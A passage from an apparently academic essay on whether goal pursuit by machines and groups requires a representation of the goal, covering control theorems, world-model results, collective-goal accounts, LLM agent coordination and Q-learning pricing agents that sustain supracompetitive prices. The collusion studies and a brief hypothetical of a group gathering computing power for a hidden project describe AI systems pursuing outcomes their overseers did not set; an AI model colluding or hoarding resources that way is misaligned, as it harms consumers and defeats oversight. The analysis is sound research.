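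Rodney Brooks's robots look more resourceful. Brooks built them from simple behaviours that link sensing to action, with no central plan or model of the world. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he describes Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers, and its arm drew back whenever the hand had grasped something. If a person handed Herbert a can, the robot would therefore take it as if it had found the can itself, although no part of it represented being given one.

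Herbert shows that a system with a few well-chosen reactions can cope with situations for which it has no plan, but only where those reactions happen to lead to the right result. If someone moved all the cans into a closed cupboard, none of the reactions described would make Herbert try the door. A designer could add a reaction for opening cupboards, but then the designer, not Herbert, would have found the new means of reaching the cans.

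Barandiaran and Rama try to explain how an agent changes its means without assuming that it encodes its goal. They reject the simplest version of their idea, that any attractor is a goal, because wherever a system ended up would then count as its goal. The system could never fail, and every living thing would have death as its goal. They require a goal to shape behaviour from start to finish. The agent has to compensate for disturbances or try another strategy when it meets an obstacle. If it succeeds, it has to move on to something else, and if it fails, it has to adjust its approach, try a different one or give up in favour of another goal.

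Barandiaran and Rama illustrate this with a party guest who wants ginger ale. The guest looks in the refrigerator and the pantry, then tries a shop, and finds some at a café. The marble fails their test because it has no other strategy to try and doesn't move on to anything when it reaches the bottom. The governor and Herbert don't pass it either. Barandiaran and Rama tie goals to an agent whose habits depend on and maintain one another, and they doubt that failure matters in this way to a machine. So their theory doesn't support the claim that the governor or Herbert has an unrepresented goal.

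It's also unclear how far their theory differs from the representation criterion. Some state has to keep the guest looking for ginger ale, rather than beer, as the search moves from the refrigerator to the café. If that state steers the search, persists while there is no ginger ale and would send the guest after tonic water if someone edited it, it meets the four conditions for a goal representation. Barandiaran and Rama would say the goal belongs to the shape of the whole activity and is not a separate part of the guest. But the criterion requires only a state that plays the right role, which could be spread over many parts. Barandiaran and Rama also allow that different theorists might describe the guest's readiness to change course as a representation or as a set of dispositions.

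Their main experimental case shows how hard it is to decide between these descriptions. An adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A while a baby aged 8 to 12 months watches and then finds it. The adult then hides the toy at place B, in full view. A few seconds later, the baby reaches for A again. Jean Piaget, who discovered this error, explained it by the baby's representation of the toy.

Esther Thelen and Linda Smith instead attributed the A-not-B error to a habit of movement. In support of their view, babies are more likely to make the error the more often they have reached for A, and they do much better if they stand up for the B trials than if they stay seated. But babies don't reliably make the error when they only have to look for the toy, so they may keep track of where it is even while reaching for the wrong place out of habit. If so, failing to switch to a new means doesn't show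 that a system has no representation of its goal.

### How far the criterion reaches

None of these arguments shows that all goal pursuit requires a goal representation. Wiring can steer a machine toward a target, and simple rules can guide a spider around an obstacle. Someone who denied that the machine or the spider pursues a goal would be assuming that pursuit requires representation without arguing for it.

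The arguments are stronger for a more demanding kind of pursuit, in which a system seeks a specific outcome that is absent and switches to means that neither its design nor its training supplied. A supporter of implicit goal-directedness can accept this. Consider an inventor who tries to build a perpetual motion machine. The laws of nature rule out such a machine, so no causal process could be converging on it. It is hard to say what the inventor is trying to do without mentioning a representation of the machine.

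Representation is the best available explanation of this kind of pursuit, but it has not been proven necessary even here. A system might also find a new means by blind trial and error, using only a signal that makes it stop when it succeeds. To rule that out, an investigator would need to check whether the system favours effective means before trying them, and whether editing the supposed goal changes its choices. The same choice between a modest notion of pursuit and this more demanding one arises for theories that do not require collective goals to be represented.

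## Theorems about internal models, applied to groups

A proof that good control requires an internal model might apply to a team as well as a single machine if it relied only on how well the system performs. Much depends on what "model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and video generators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

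### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, asked whether controlling a complicated system, such as the traffic around an airport, requires building a model of it. In their set-up, a system produces events with fixed probabilities, a regulator responds, and the event and response together determine an outcome. Regulation is more successful the less outcomes vary, as measured by their entropy, H = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

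Suppose a room is at 10°C on cold nights and 20°C on mild ones, and a heater can warm it by 10°C. A regulator that heats only on cold nights always produces 20°C. If it sometimes left the heater off on a cold night, the room would sometimes be at 10°C and the entropy would rise. The proof generalises this. If a regulator's responses to the same event led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by favouring one response over the other, so it would not be the best possible regulator. All the best regulator's responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest of the best regulators uses only one response to each event.

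Conant and Ashby call this assignment a model of the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that it could assign the same action to every event. For example, a blind that is always shut keeps a room equally dark whatever the weather. It regulates the light perfectly, but its "model" of the weather is just the rule "stay shut". The proof also doesn't depend on a goal. Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes but then measure success by low entropy instead, so a heater that kept a room at a steady 5°C all winter would score as well as one that kept it at 20°C.

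Later work has not established what the theorem was originally meant to show. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a different version, in which an agent regulates well if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer can use the true environment as the model in this interpretation, but a simpler model may make more sense. A system could satisfy this theorem without using any of its states as a representation.

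The original theorem applies unchanged to a group, since a "response" can be the combined actions of many members. It implies that the simplest of the best groups always responds to the same event with the same combination of actions. Ten people who each kept a blind shut would meet this condition even if none of them knew anything about the weather.

### The internal model principle

In 1976, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle, which uses "model" in a much stronger sense. They studied linear systems, in which doubling every input doubles every output. They showed that a controller must meet two conditions to remove error completely and keep doing so when some of the system's properties change slightly. It must use feedback from the quantity it controls, and it must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to follow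 or cancel out.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version of the principle that uses only sets and functions. He assumes that the whole system settles into a pattern set by the outside world, that tracking becomes perfect, and that outside signals drive the controller only when there is an error. He also assumes that the controller's states distinguish the states of the outside world.

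A motorised telescope that follows a star shows how the proof works. While the telescope points exactly at the star, the error is zero, so the controller receives no signal about where to turn next. But the star keeps moving across the sky, so the controller's own dynamics must produce the same motion to keep the telescope on target.

The copy can be very simple. A steam engine's governor lets the engine slow down under a heavier load. Engineers can remove this error with an integrator, a component that adds up past errors and holds the total when the error reaches zero. The integrator can then keep the valve further open after the error is gone. It counts as an internal model because its output stays constant when the error is zero, just as the target speed stays constant.

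This kind of model comes closer to a goal than Conant and Ashby's, since it copies the motion of what the controller is meant to follow. However, it fails the editing test. If an engineer changed the telescope's internal model so that it ran too slowly, the telescope would lag behind the same star rather than pursue a different one. The star is the target because of the comparison between where the telescope points and where the star is, which the engineer has not changed.

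### Members that have to move together

Wieland, Sepulchre and Allgöwer (2011) proved a version of the internal model principle for groups in *An internal model principle is necessary and sufficient for linear output synchronization*. They studied networks of linear systems that differ from one another and whose connections may run one way and change over time. They assumed that a controller could stabilise each system, that each system's outputs revealed any unstable motion inside it, and that the network was at least loosely connected. Under these assumptions, the systems can synchronise if and only if they meet an internal model requirement, provided that the shared motion grows no faster than some power of time.

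The reason is much the same as for the telescope. Suppose several robot arms of different weights have to swing in time, and each corrects itself by the difference between its position and its neighbours'. Once they swing together, the differences are zero and the corrections stop. Each arm then has to produce the common swing by itself, so its own dynamics must be able to generate it. *Multiplex PI-Control for Consensus in Networks of Heterogeneous Linear Agents* (2015) states the condition in terms of each system's spectrum, a set of numbers that characterises its natural motions. The members' spectra must overlap for them to synchronise exactly on anything but a trivial motion.

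Engineers often meet this requirement by giving every member a copy of the same reference generator. *Simple synchronization protocols for heterogeneous networks* (2017) counts this as a drawback, because a formally decentralised method then assumes that the members already share a model. Members don't always have to start with a shared model, however. In *On Distributed Internal Model Principle for Output Regulation over Time-Varying Networks* (2016), only some members have access to the outside dynamics the group must follow. The others begin without an accurate model, and the members' models converge as they interact.

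The theorem implies that every member contains the common model, so it offers little support for the idea that a group can know something its members don't. However, a model of a regular swing fixes the swing's frequency but not its timing or size, which depend on how the arms started and how they influenced one another. No arm contains those details in advance, but nothing suggests that the group is aiming for them, so they look like a case of convergence.

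The theorem also covers only a narrow kind of cooperation, in which members do the same thing and stop correcting one another once they agree. In a group with a division of labour, one member may depend on another's messages throughout the task, so it need not be able to produce the whole pattern alone. There are exceptions even among synchronising systems. *Multiplex PI-Control for Consensus in Networks of Heterogeneous Linear Agents* treats a consensus problem to which the internal-model argument does not apply.

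### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues make the most direct attempt to connect flexible behaviour with an internal model. They dispute Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour can do without explicit representations. Their theorem is about agents that can pursue many goals, unlike Brooks's can-collecting robot.

The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent can see the current state, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, takes the history so far and a goal as inputs. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, and the length of the sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal may also consist of alternative sequences, any one of which satisfies it.

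Under the theorem's regret bound, the agent's chance of achieving each goal up to depth n must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Under these conditions, the policy alone is enough to estimate every transition probability. If the true probability is p, the error of the estimate is at most

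√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door ten times, and the door opens on 70% of pushes. Before it starts pushing, the robot must turn left to bet that the door will open at most r times, or right to bet that it will open more than r times. The chance of more than six openings is about 65%, so a good robot turns right when r is six. The chance of more than seven is about 38%, so it turns left when r is seven. An observer who raises r one step at a time and sees the robot switch at seven can infer that the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes, without looking inside the robot or watching the door.

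More pushes give a more precise estimate, while a less reliable robot makes the point at which it switches harder to locate. With δ at 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error bound for this door is about 0.07. Reducing the bound to 0.007 would require a depth of about 10,000.

Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

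A second theorem shows that short-sighted agents are an exception. Such an agent is optimal for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, but its policy places no useful limits on the transition probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. For example, a robot that always tries the better of two doors would act the same whether their chances of success were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

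"Model" here means a set of probabilities that someone could work out from the policy. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The theorem shows that the agent has the information, but not that the agent uses it as a representation.

### Extensions and criticisms

The original theorem assumes an agent that never chooses at random and can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that randomises still reveals the probabilities, although an observer gets a worse estimate of them and δ must be below one half. The paper also shows that the theorem needs the agent to be competent at far fewer goals than the original statement requires.

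*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that an agent has low average regret over a set of test goals, rather than competence at every goal. When part of the environment is hidden, Nayebi notes, different hidden dynamics can look the same to the agent, so its choices need not reveal which are real. But its memory must still distinguish between pasts that call for different predictions. He adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

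A more serious criticism is that the agent may not be competent enough. The bound suggests that using deeper goals can make a model as accurate as we like, but only if the agent remains competent at them. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that respond only to the current state and the goal. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, it violates any fixed regret bound at some depth. They propose testing one transition at a time, which gives tighter estimates for the transitions the agent handles well. For the other transitions, any model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must differ substantially from the real environment. For example, a web-browsing agent might have an accurate model of logging in to a site and a poor one of pages it never needs.

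### One policy, many members

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning already describe a group's behaviour as a single policy. In *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026), each member chooses its action based on its own history of observations and actions. The members' simultaneous actions form a joint action, and their policies form a joint policy. Richens and colleagues prove their theorem for a single agent, so applying it to a joint policy is an inference. But the proof depends on the agent's competence, not on how it is built, so it should hold for a group that meets the same conditions.

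Suppose a team of three robots faces the sticky door, which opens only when two latches are free. One robot has learned that the upper latch is free on seven pushes in eight. Another has learned that the lower latch is free on four pushes in five, whatever the upper latch does. They send these figures to the third, which multiplies them and chooses the team's first turn. The product is 0.7, so the team switches from right to left when r reaches seven. An observer can therefore recover the probability that the door opens from the team's behaviour.

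The observer could not recover the probability from any one robot's policy. The first robot's policy is compatible with any probability up to 7/8, and the second's with any up to 4/5. The third's is arithmetic that would work for any door. The third robot does calculate 0.7 while deciding, so one could argue that it has the model at that moment. In a more elaborate arrangement, the first two robots could send coded signals that are uninformative on their own and, when combined, show only which way to turn. Then no member would hold the figure even briefly.

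This result depends on the messages. Suppose that every robot hears the goal and makes its first move without hearing from the others. The theorem requires competence at all goals up to a given depth, including goals in which one particular robot places the bet while the others must make some fixed move. To do well at those goals, that robot has to switch at the right value of r, so an observer could recover the probability from its policy alone. The same would be true of each of the others. A group can therefore have a model that no member has only if its members inform one another before they act, some of them don't know the goal, or the group is competent at a narrower range of goals than the theorem assumes.

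Engineers put models of the whole team in different places. *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment* (2026) explains that a robot with a limited view and poor communication may struggle to represent how its team behaves as a whole. One solution it describes is for every robot to carry two models, one of itself and one of the team. *MA-JEPA* (2026) instead uses a joint model of the interactions between agents only during training, after which each agent acts with a local model. The method matched or beat the best reported average win rate on four of eight maps from a benchmark based on the computer game StarCraft. These agents can coordinate without a joint model running anywhere in the group, though their policies may still carry information from the one used in training.

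### A model of the world is not a goal

Even if a group must contain a model of how the world responds, it doesn't follow that the group represents its goal. A fire brigade and a gang of arsonists could use the same model of how fire spreads through a building. Like a belief, the model is meant to fit the world, and it doesn't determine whether the group wants the building to burn.

The 2025 theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it takes the goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare their procedure with two older ones. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their procedure derives a model from a policy and a goal. In the door example, the observer tells the robot what counts as success each time and looks only at how it turns.

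An agent of this kind passes something like the editing test, since giving it a different goal makes it pursue a different outcome. But the theorem assumes this ability and does not derive it from the agent's competence. The assumption matters more for a group, because someone has to give the team of robots its goal. In the latch example, the third robot receives the goal and so represents what the team is trying to achieve. The no-member condition therefore fails for the goal, even though it holds for the model.

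In the theorem, the policy receives the goal as an input at every step, so the theorem doesn't show that the policy stores the goal. Suppose instead that a group receives its goal only once, and that two different goals would later require different actions even if the group observed the same things in between. Then something must preserve the difference between the goals. It could be one member's memory, a shared file, or the states of several members, which might reveal the difference only when examined together.

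This still doesn't show that the group represents the outcome. The group might have turned its goal into a list of steps at the start and kept only the list, like the driver who has only a card of turns to the hospital. An investigator could test this by blocking the route and seeing whether the group uses its model of the world to look for another.

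## Accounts of collective goals that require no representation

On several accounts, a group's behaviour and the way its members coordinate it are enough for the group to have a collective goal, even if nothing in the group represents that goal. An investigator can study this behaviour by blocking the group's route and observing what it does next. These accounts are the strongest opposition to the representation criterion because they seem to fit groups whose members know nothing about the whole.

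### Goals that belong to actions

*Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2022) starts from an ambiguity in ordinary language. When leaves fall from a tree, each leaf falls, but when leaves block a drain, they do it together and no single leaf blocks it. Statements about the goals of actions are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose two hunters, each unaware of the other, shoot the same bear. Neither shot alone would have killed it, but the two together do. Each hunter's action is directed at the bear's death, but the two actions are not collectively directed at it. If two friends go hunting together and shoot a bear in the same way, their actions are also collectively directed at its death.

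On Butterfill and Sinigaglia's account, an outcome is a collective goal of several actions when the actions are directed at it and this is not just a matter of each action being directed at it separately. They draw on Bennett to explain what directs the actions. A "state, structure or situation" must coordinate them in a way that would normally help bring the outcome about. This could be an intention, but also a habit, a biological function or the scent marks that foraging bees leave.

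They call the account mechanistically neutral because it separates the question of what makes actions joint from the question of which states cause them. Most philosophers answer the first question by appealing to shared intentions, which commits them to a view about the second. Butterfill and Sinigaglia leave it to research to settle whether shared intentions exist and whether people need them to act together. They point out that biologists knew little about what directs leaf-cutter ants' actions when they discovered that the ants protect and feed the fungus they farm.

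Suppose twenty ants are dragging a dead beetle to their nest, and none could move it alone. Each pulls towards the nest but adjusts its pull when the beetle moves another way. The beetle transmits each ant's force to the others, and this coordinates their pulls so that the beetle normally reaches the nest. Its arrival is therefore a collective goal of their actions, even if no ant represents the beetle being in the nest. If the ants ignored one another's pulls, the beetle might still arrive, but the case would be more like that of the two villagers.

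If a twig blocks the ants and they press the beetle against it until they tire, they still have the collective goal. The definition concerns what their coordination would normally achieve and doesn't require them to try another way round. It may even apply to Schelling's board, since each piece responds to where the others are and these responses normally divide the board. Butterfill and Sinigaglia could reply that responding to one another is not the same as coordinating, but they don't explain the difference. They claim only that the notion identifies collective goals in a limited range of cases.

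*Could Motor Representations Ground Collective Goals?*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, separately proposes motor representations as one mechanism that could give people's actions a collective goal. A motor representation is a state the brain uses to prepare and carry out small actions, such as grasping a mug. The paper begins with someone passing a mug from one hand to the other. The giving hand may prepare to let go just before the receiving hand has a firm hold. A motor representation of the whole movement helps explain this timing.

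When two people pass a mug between them, each may represent the mug's whole journey in the same way. This proposal requires each person to have a motor representation of the joint outcome, which sets off a process like planning. The resulting plan in each person must cover both people's movements, and the two plans must match, and not by chance. Each person's movements must then fit the movements they have planned for the other, which match those the other is preparing to make. Janeen Loehr and colleagues found evidence that pianists playing a duet monitor the chord they produce together as well as their own notes. Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science describes the direct evidence for the proposal as still quite limited.

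If the proposal is right, some collective goals satisfy the representation criterion but fail the no-member condition, because every participant represents the joint outcome. The neutral definition covers these people as well as the ants. An investigator who knows that a group has a collective goal in this sense therefore can't conclude from that whether anything represents it, or where.

### Treating a group as an agent

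The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can often predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In one of his examples, a programmer says that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The program contains no statement of this aim, and the tendency results from many other instructions, but an opponent could use the description to predict its moves. For Dennett, the description can still be true because it captures a real pattern in how the program plays.

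Deborah Tollefsen applies this approach, known as interpretivism, to organisations. On this view, if treating a company as having beliefs and goals reliably explains what it does, then it has them, and nobody needs to find a matching internal state. This fits how people deal with companies, since competitors can often work out a company's goals without reading its internal memos.

But one can describe almost anything as having a goal. Dennett discussed the example of a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is, and replied that this description lets us predict nothing we couldn't predict without it. Schelling's board is harder to dismiss, because saying that it "wants" to be divided lets us predict roughly where it will end up from almost any starting position, with far less work than tracing every move. The prediction fails when the pieces can't travel far enough and get stuck. An interpretivist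 who wants to exclude the board therefore has to require successful predictions of how a system handles obstacles, as well as of where it usually ends up.

Peck and Chemero (2024), in *Questioning Two Common Assumptions concerning Group Agency and Group Cognition*, argue that most theories of group agency assume that individuals are the standard case of an agent and that thinking requires representations. They suggest dropping both assumptions and doing without representations altogether. They draw on ecological psychology, which explains perception and action by the continuing interaction between an organism and its surroundings rather than by inner models of those surroundings. If a group's coordination would lead us to classify its behaviour as an action, they think we should count it as one, even if the members' representations played no substantial part.

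Peck and Chemero use the example of Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on US naval ships. In harbours and bays, the crew works out the ship's position every three minutes. Two sailors on deck take bearings on landmarks and telephone them to a third, who writes them down, and a fourth plots them on a chart. Hutchins found that a sailor may not know how to complete the whole task, or even what part their own work plays in it. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig had argued that a group's solving a problem consists of each member intentionally contributing to the solution. Peck and Chemero reply that this can't be true of sailors who don't know what the problem is.

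The example is a better argument against Ludwig than against representation. The bearings, the written record and the lines on the chart all represent something, and Peck and Chemero themselves describe this sort of group thinking as observably computational. The chart shows where the ship is, not where it should go, so it doesn't represent a goal. Their example of improvising jazz musicians supports their argument better. A study found that the musicians' bodily movements can become coupled, and that this coupling coincides with moments when their melodies are in step. However, something in the musicians could still represent the music they are trying to make.

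Peck and Chemero accept that any biological system may count as an agent on their approach, but they think some systems could be agents to a greater degree than others. They also suggest that the approach could explain systemic discrimination, in which one group may act against another without any individual intending it. Schelling warned against this inference. A pattern that nobody intends might be an action of the group or a by-product of many separate choices, and Peck and Chemero's sketch includes no test for telling which.

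### One agent in place of many

Jørgensen and colleagues give the behavioural view a mathematical form that can be tested. Their model describes each decision, the policy that produces it, and how that policy would change if other policies or the workings of the environment changed. They call any arrangement of these other policies and workings a context.

Next, they choose a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and a rationality relation. For each context, this relation lists the policies that a rational agent with that utility function could adopt. They mainly use a version called best response, which lists the policies with the highest expected utility if everything else stays the same. A decision-maker counts as an agent with that utility function if its actual policy is on the list in every context.

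One way to test whether a group is one agent is to build a simpler model in which a single decision replaces several. A fixed set of rules translates values and changes in the detailed model into values and changes in the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if changing the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the change first and then running the simple model. If the abstraction is valid and its single decision-maker counts as an agent, the group behaves as one agent.

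Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither has the reward itself as its utility. The critic's utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are, even when it predicts failure, and the actor's depends only on the critic's prediction.

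Suppose that action A leads to a sunny room 30% of the time and action B 60%. A sunny room brings a reward with probability 0.8, and a dark one with probability 0.1. The critic predicts 0.31 for A and 0.52 for B, so the actor chooses B. If the two reward probabilities are swapped, the predictions become 0.59 and 0.38, and the actor switches to A. In each case, the pair does what a single agent maximising reward would do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of the probabilities in their model. The proof also solves a puzzle raised by a standard test, which had suggested that neither the actor nor the critic had an incentive to influence the state of the world, although the system as a whole seemed to have one.

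The critic's predictions represent reward, but they are reports. If someone edited them, the critic would correct them once it learned from new results. Changing what earns a reward would change what the pair pursues, but the reward comes from outside the pair. So the pair behaves as if it had a goal that neither part has, though its behaviour alone doesn't show where that goal is or whether anything represents it.

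A group can share a goal without behaving as one agent. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If each expects the other to choose 0, neither can do better by switching, so both can keep choosing 0. A single agent making both choices would choose 1 each time. The pair can be treated as one agent if each member instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Whether a group counts as one agent therefore depends partly on what kind of rationality the investigator attributes to its members.

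The framework can also rule out collective agency. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial if its policy differs between at least two contexts. They prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member's policy stays the same in all contexts and the translation loses no information about the inputs to the group's decision. This is because the way the members respond together can't change if no member's way of responding does.

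This gives a principled reason to exclude Schelling's board, since each piece follows the same rule whatever happens elsewhere. It would also exclude the ants with the beetle, if their reactions are wired in. A fixed policy can respond to what a member senses but can't change when the same action starts to have a different effect. By this standard, a thermostat doesn't count as a non-trivial agent either, because it keeps switching the same way when someone connects it to a cooler. The representation criterion and the behavioural view therefore classify the thermostat differently, since it seems to represent a goal but never changes its policy.

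### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues then asked how well a one-agent model predicts the results of real procedures for combining preferences. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, each of which voted on its own level of pollution. Every citizen gained from some pollution at home, with diminishing returns, and lost from the world total. The researchers reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as taxes or campaigns might, and calculated the pollution levels at which no one had a reason to change their vote.

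The simpler model treated each country as one agent with the same kind of utility function as a citizen. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into a new preference for each country, then tested it on another 500 sets. Their baseline always predicted that pollution would stay at the levels from before any change.

| Voting method | One-agent model's error compared with the baseline's | Baseline's error | One-agent model's error |
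|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 95.0% lower | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% lower | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | 9.3% higher | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under VCG voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and each country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. The one-agent model is guaranteed to fit, because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each of them. Median voting doesn't guarantee this fit, so the 88.6% is more informative. But the baseline ignored the changes, while the network received the change for every citizen. The comparison doesn't include a network that predicts pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, and such a network might have done just as well.

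Under random dictator, a randomly chosen citizen's preferences decide each country's level. The one-agent model did 9.3% worse than the baseline, even though a member represents every result, since each country ends up with what its dictator wants, given what the others do. Because the dictator keeps changing, no single utility function predicts the country's choices. With one permanent dictator, the model would fit exactly, although the goal would belong to that citizen. The model can also fit perfectly under VCG voting, even when the chosen level is no citizen's favourite. We therefore can't infer whether any member represents the outcome from how well the one-agent model predicts a country's behaviour.

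### Guessing a number without talking

Another approach is to look for information that a group carries only jointly. On a staircase with a light switch at each end, we need to know the positions of both switches to tell whether the light is on. Information theorists call this synergy. By contrast, if two thermometers in the same room give the same reading, their information is redundant.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this idea to test groups of ten language-model agents playing a guessing game. Each agent named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or one another's guesses, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 57, the total is too low when all ten guess 5 and too high when they all guess 6. The group can succeed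 only if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs.

One of Riedl's measures compares how well the whole group's error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

S = I(V<sub>t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> I(X<sub>k,t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>)

V is the difference between the group's total and the target, X<sub>k</sub> is agent k's guess compared with an equal share of the target, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group's error carries more information about its own future than the separate guesses do in total. The score can miss synergy, because it counts information that several agents share once for each of them. Riedl therefore also measured synergy in pairs and groups of three. To check the results, he scrambled which agent had made which guess, and separately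 shifted the agents' records in time relative to one another.

Some groups received only the rules of the game. In a second set, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation and personality. In a third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what other agents might do. Groups with only the rules showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Personas gave the agents stable differences, and adding the instruction led them to complement one another in ways that served the task. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that the interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), though neither did on its own.

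The plain groups show that members can be closely linked without working well towards anything. Synergy alone is therefore not a sign of a collective goal. The case for one is stronger in the more successful groups, but the game's instructions gave every agent the aim of hitting the target, so the no-member condition fails. Riedl also had to know the target to calculate the group's error. His test can show how a group coordinates around an outcome the investigator has already identified, but not what the group is pursuing.

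### Two sellers that keep prices high

When two pricing algorithms learn to collude, neither has the joint goal they appear to share. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that set prices by Q-learning. Each firm saw both prices from the previous round, chose one of 15 prices and received only its own profit as a reward. Prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers then forced one firm to undercut its rival for a single round, the rival cut its price too, and both prices later returned to their earlier levels.

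Calvano and colleagues read this as a scheme of reward and punishment. On that reading, it would count as collusion under Joseph Harrington's definition, which *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes. Harrington says firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. The firms look as if they are defending a joint goal, but each contains only a table estimating its own future profit from each price in each situation. No entry represents high prices as something the two firms should maintain. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still treats the learned policies as implicitly carrying out a punishment code.

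Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this reading on 1,024 pairs of trained firms after switching off their learning. Prices were on average about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one firm undercut the other, its rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006, which confirmed Calvano and colleagues' result. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead raised one firm's price to the monopoly level, its rival's price also fell, in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of starting prices led to the same final pattern, so prices in these pairs return to that pattern after any change.

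Lopes de Moraes and De Losso grant that a real punishment scheme could respond to price rises as well as cuts, but it should at least make undercutting unprofitable. The one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best departure from the pattern raised a firm's profit by 17.5% on average. The firms kept prices high because they had never tried this departure. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a similar process, in which prices stay high because firms never learn how profitable undercutting would be.

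The researchers also paired firms from different training runs. Their measure of collusion, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. This shows that the high prices depended on the particular pair, but a collective goal might also belong to the pair rather than to either firm, so the fall isn't evidence against one. The price war that followed when one firm moved towards the monopoly price is better evidence, because a pair that pursued high joint profits would have had no reason to start it.

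### A utility function that fits everything

Jørgensen and colleagues themselves state a problem with the behavioural accounts. A constant utility function gives every outcome the same value, so every policy is a best response to it. Anything then counts as an agent, including Schelling's board and the marble. They point out that such a description makes no false predictions, but only because it makes no substantial ones.

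Their requirement that an agent be non-trivial only partly solves this. It excludes things whose policy never changes, but it doesn't exclude the constant utility function. Suppose a hinge becomes stiffer in a damp climate. Its response to a push depends on its context, so with a constant utility function it meets the definition of a non-trivial agent, even though it doesn't change in order to achieve anything.

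A defender of the behavioural view can respond by choosing a utility function that ranks outcomes before seeing how the group reacts to a change. The defender then has to use it to predict how the group will respond when its usual means stop working or better ones appear. For example, the two sellers' reaction to a price rise counts against the hypothesis that they pursue joint profit, and we can see this without inspecting their tables. Behaviour can therefore distinguish some cases of convergence from goal pursuit without appealing to representation.

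This method can compare only the goals an investigator thinks of, under the changes the investigator can make. For example, a group that gathers computing power might want it for its own sake or for a later project, and either goal could lead to the same behaviour for a long time. If the investigator found a file or a pattern of messages that seemed to name the project, changing that file or pattern would be a way to tell the two goals apart before the project began.

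## Whether a group can represent what no member represents

Suppose an investigator finds a file that names a project a group seems to be working on. The file might represent the project for the group, or only for whoever reads it. If it represents the project for the group, and no member represents the project, then the group seems to have a representation that its members lack. Whether that is possible depends partly on how strictly one reads "no member represents the project".

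### Three readings of the no-member condition

On the weakest reading, no member represents the whole outcome, though each may represent part of it. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015), gives the example of a house design split into a separate blueprint for each floor. If each builder has the blueprint for only one floor, none of them represents the whole house, but each represents one floor as something to build.

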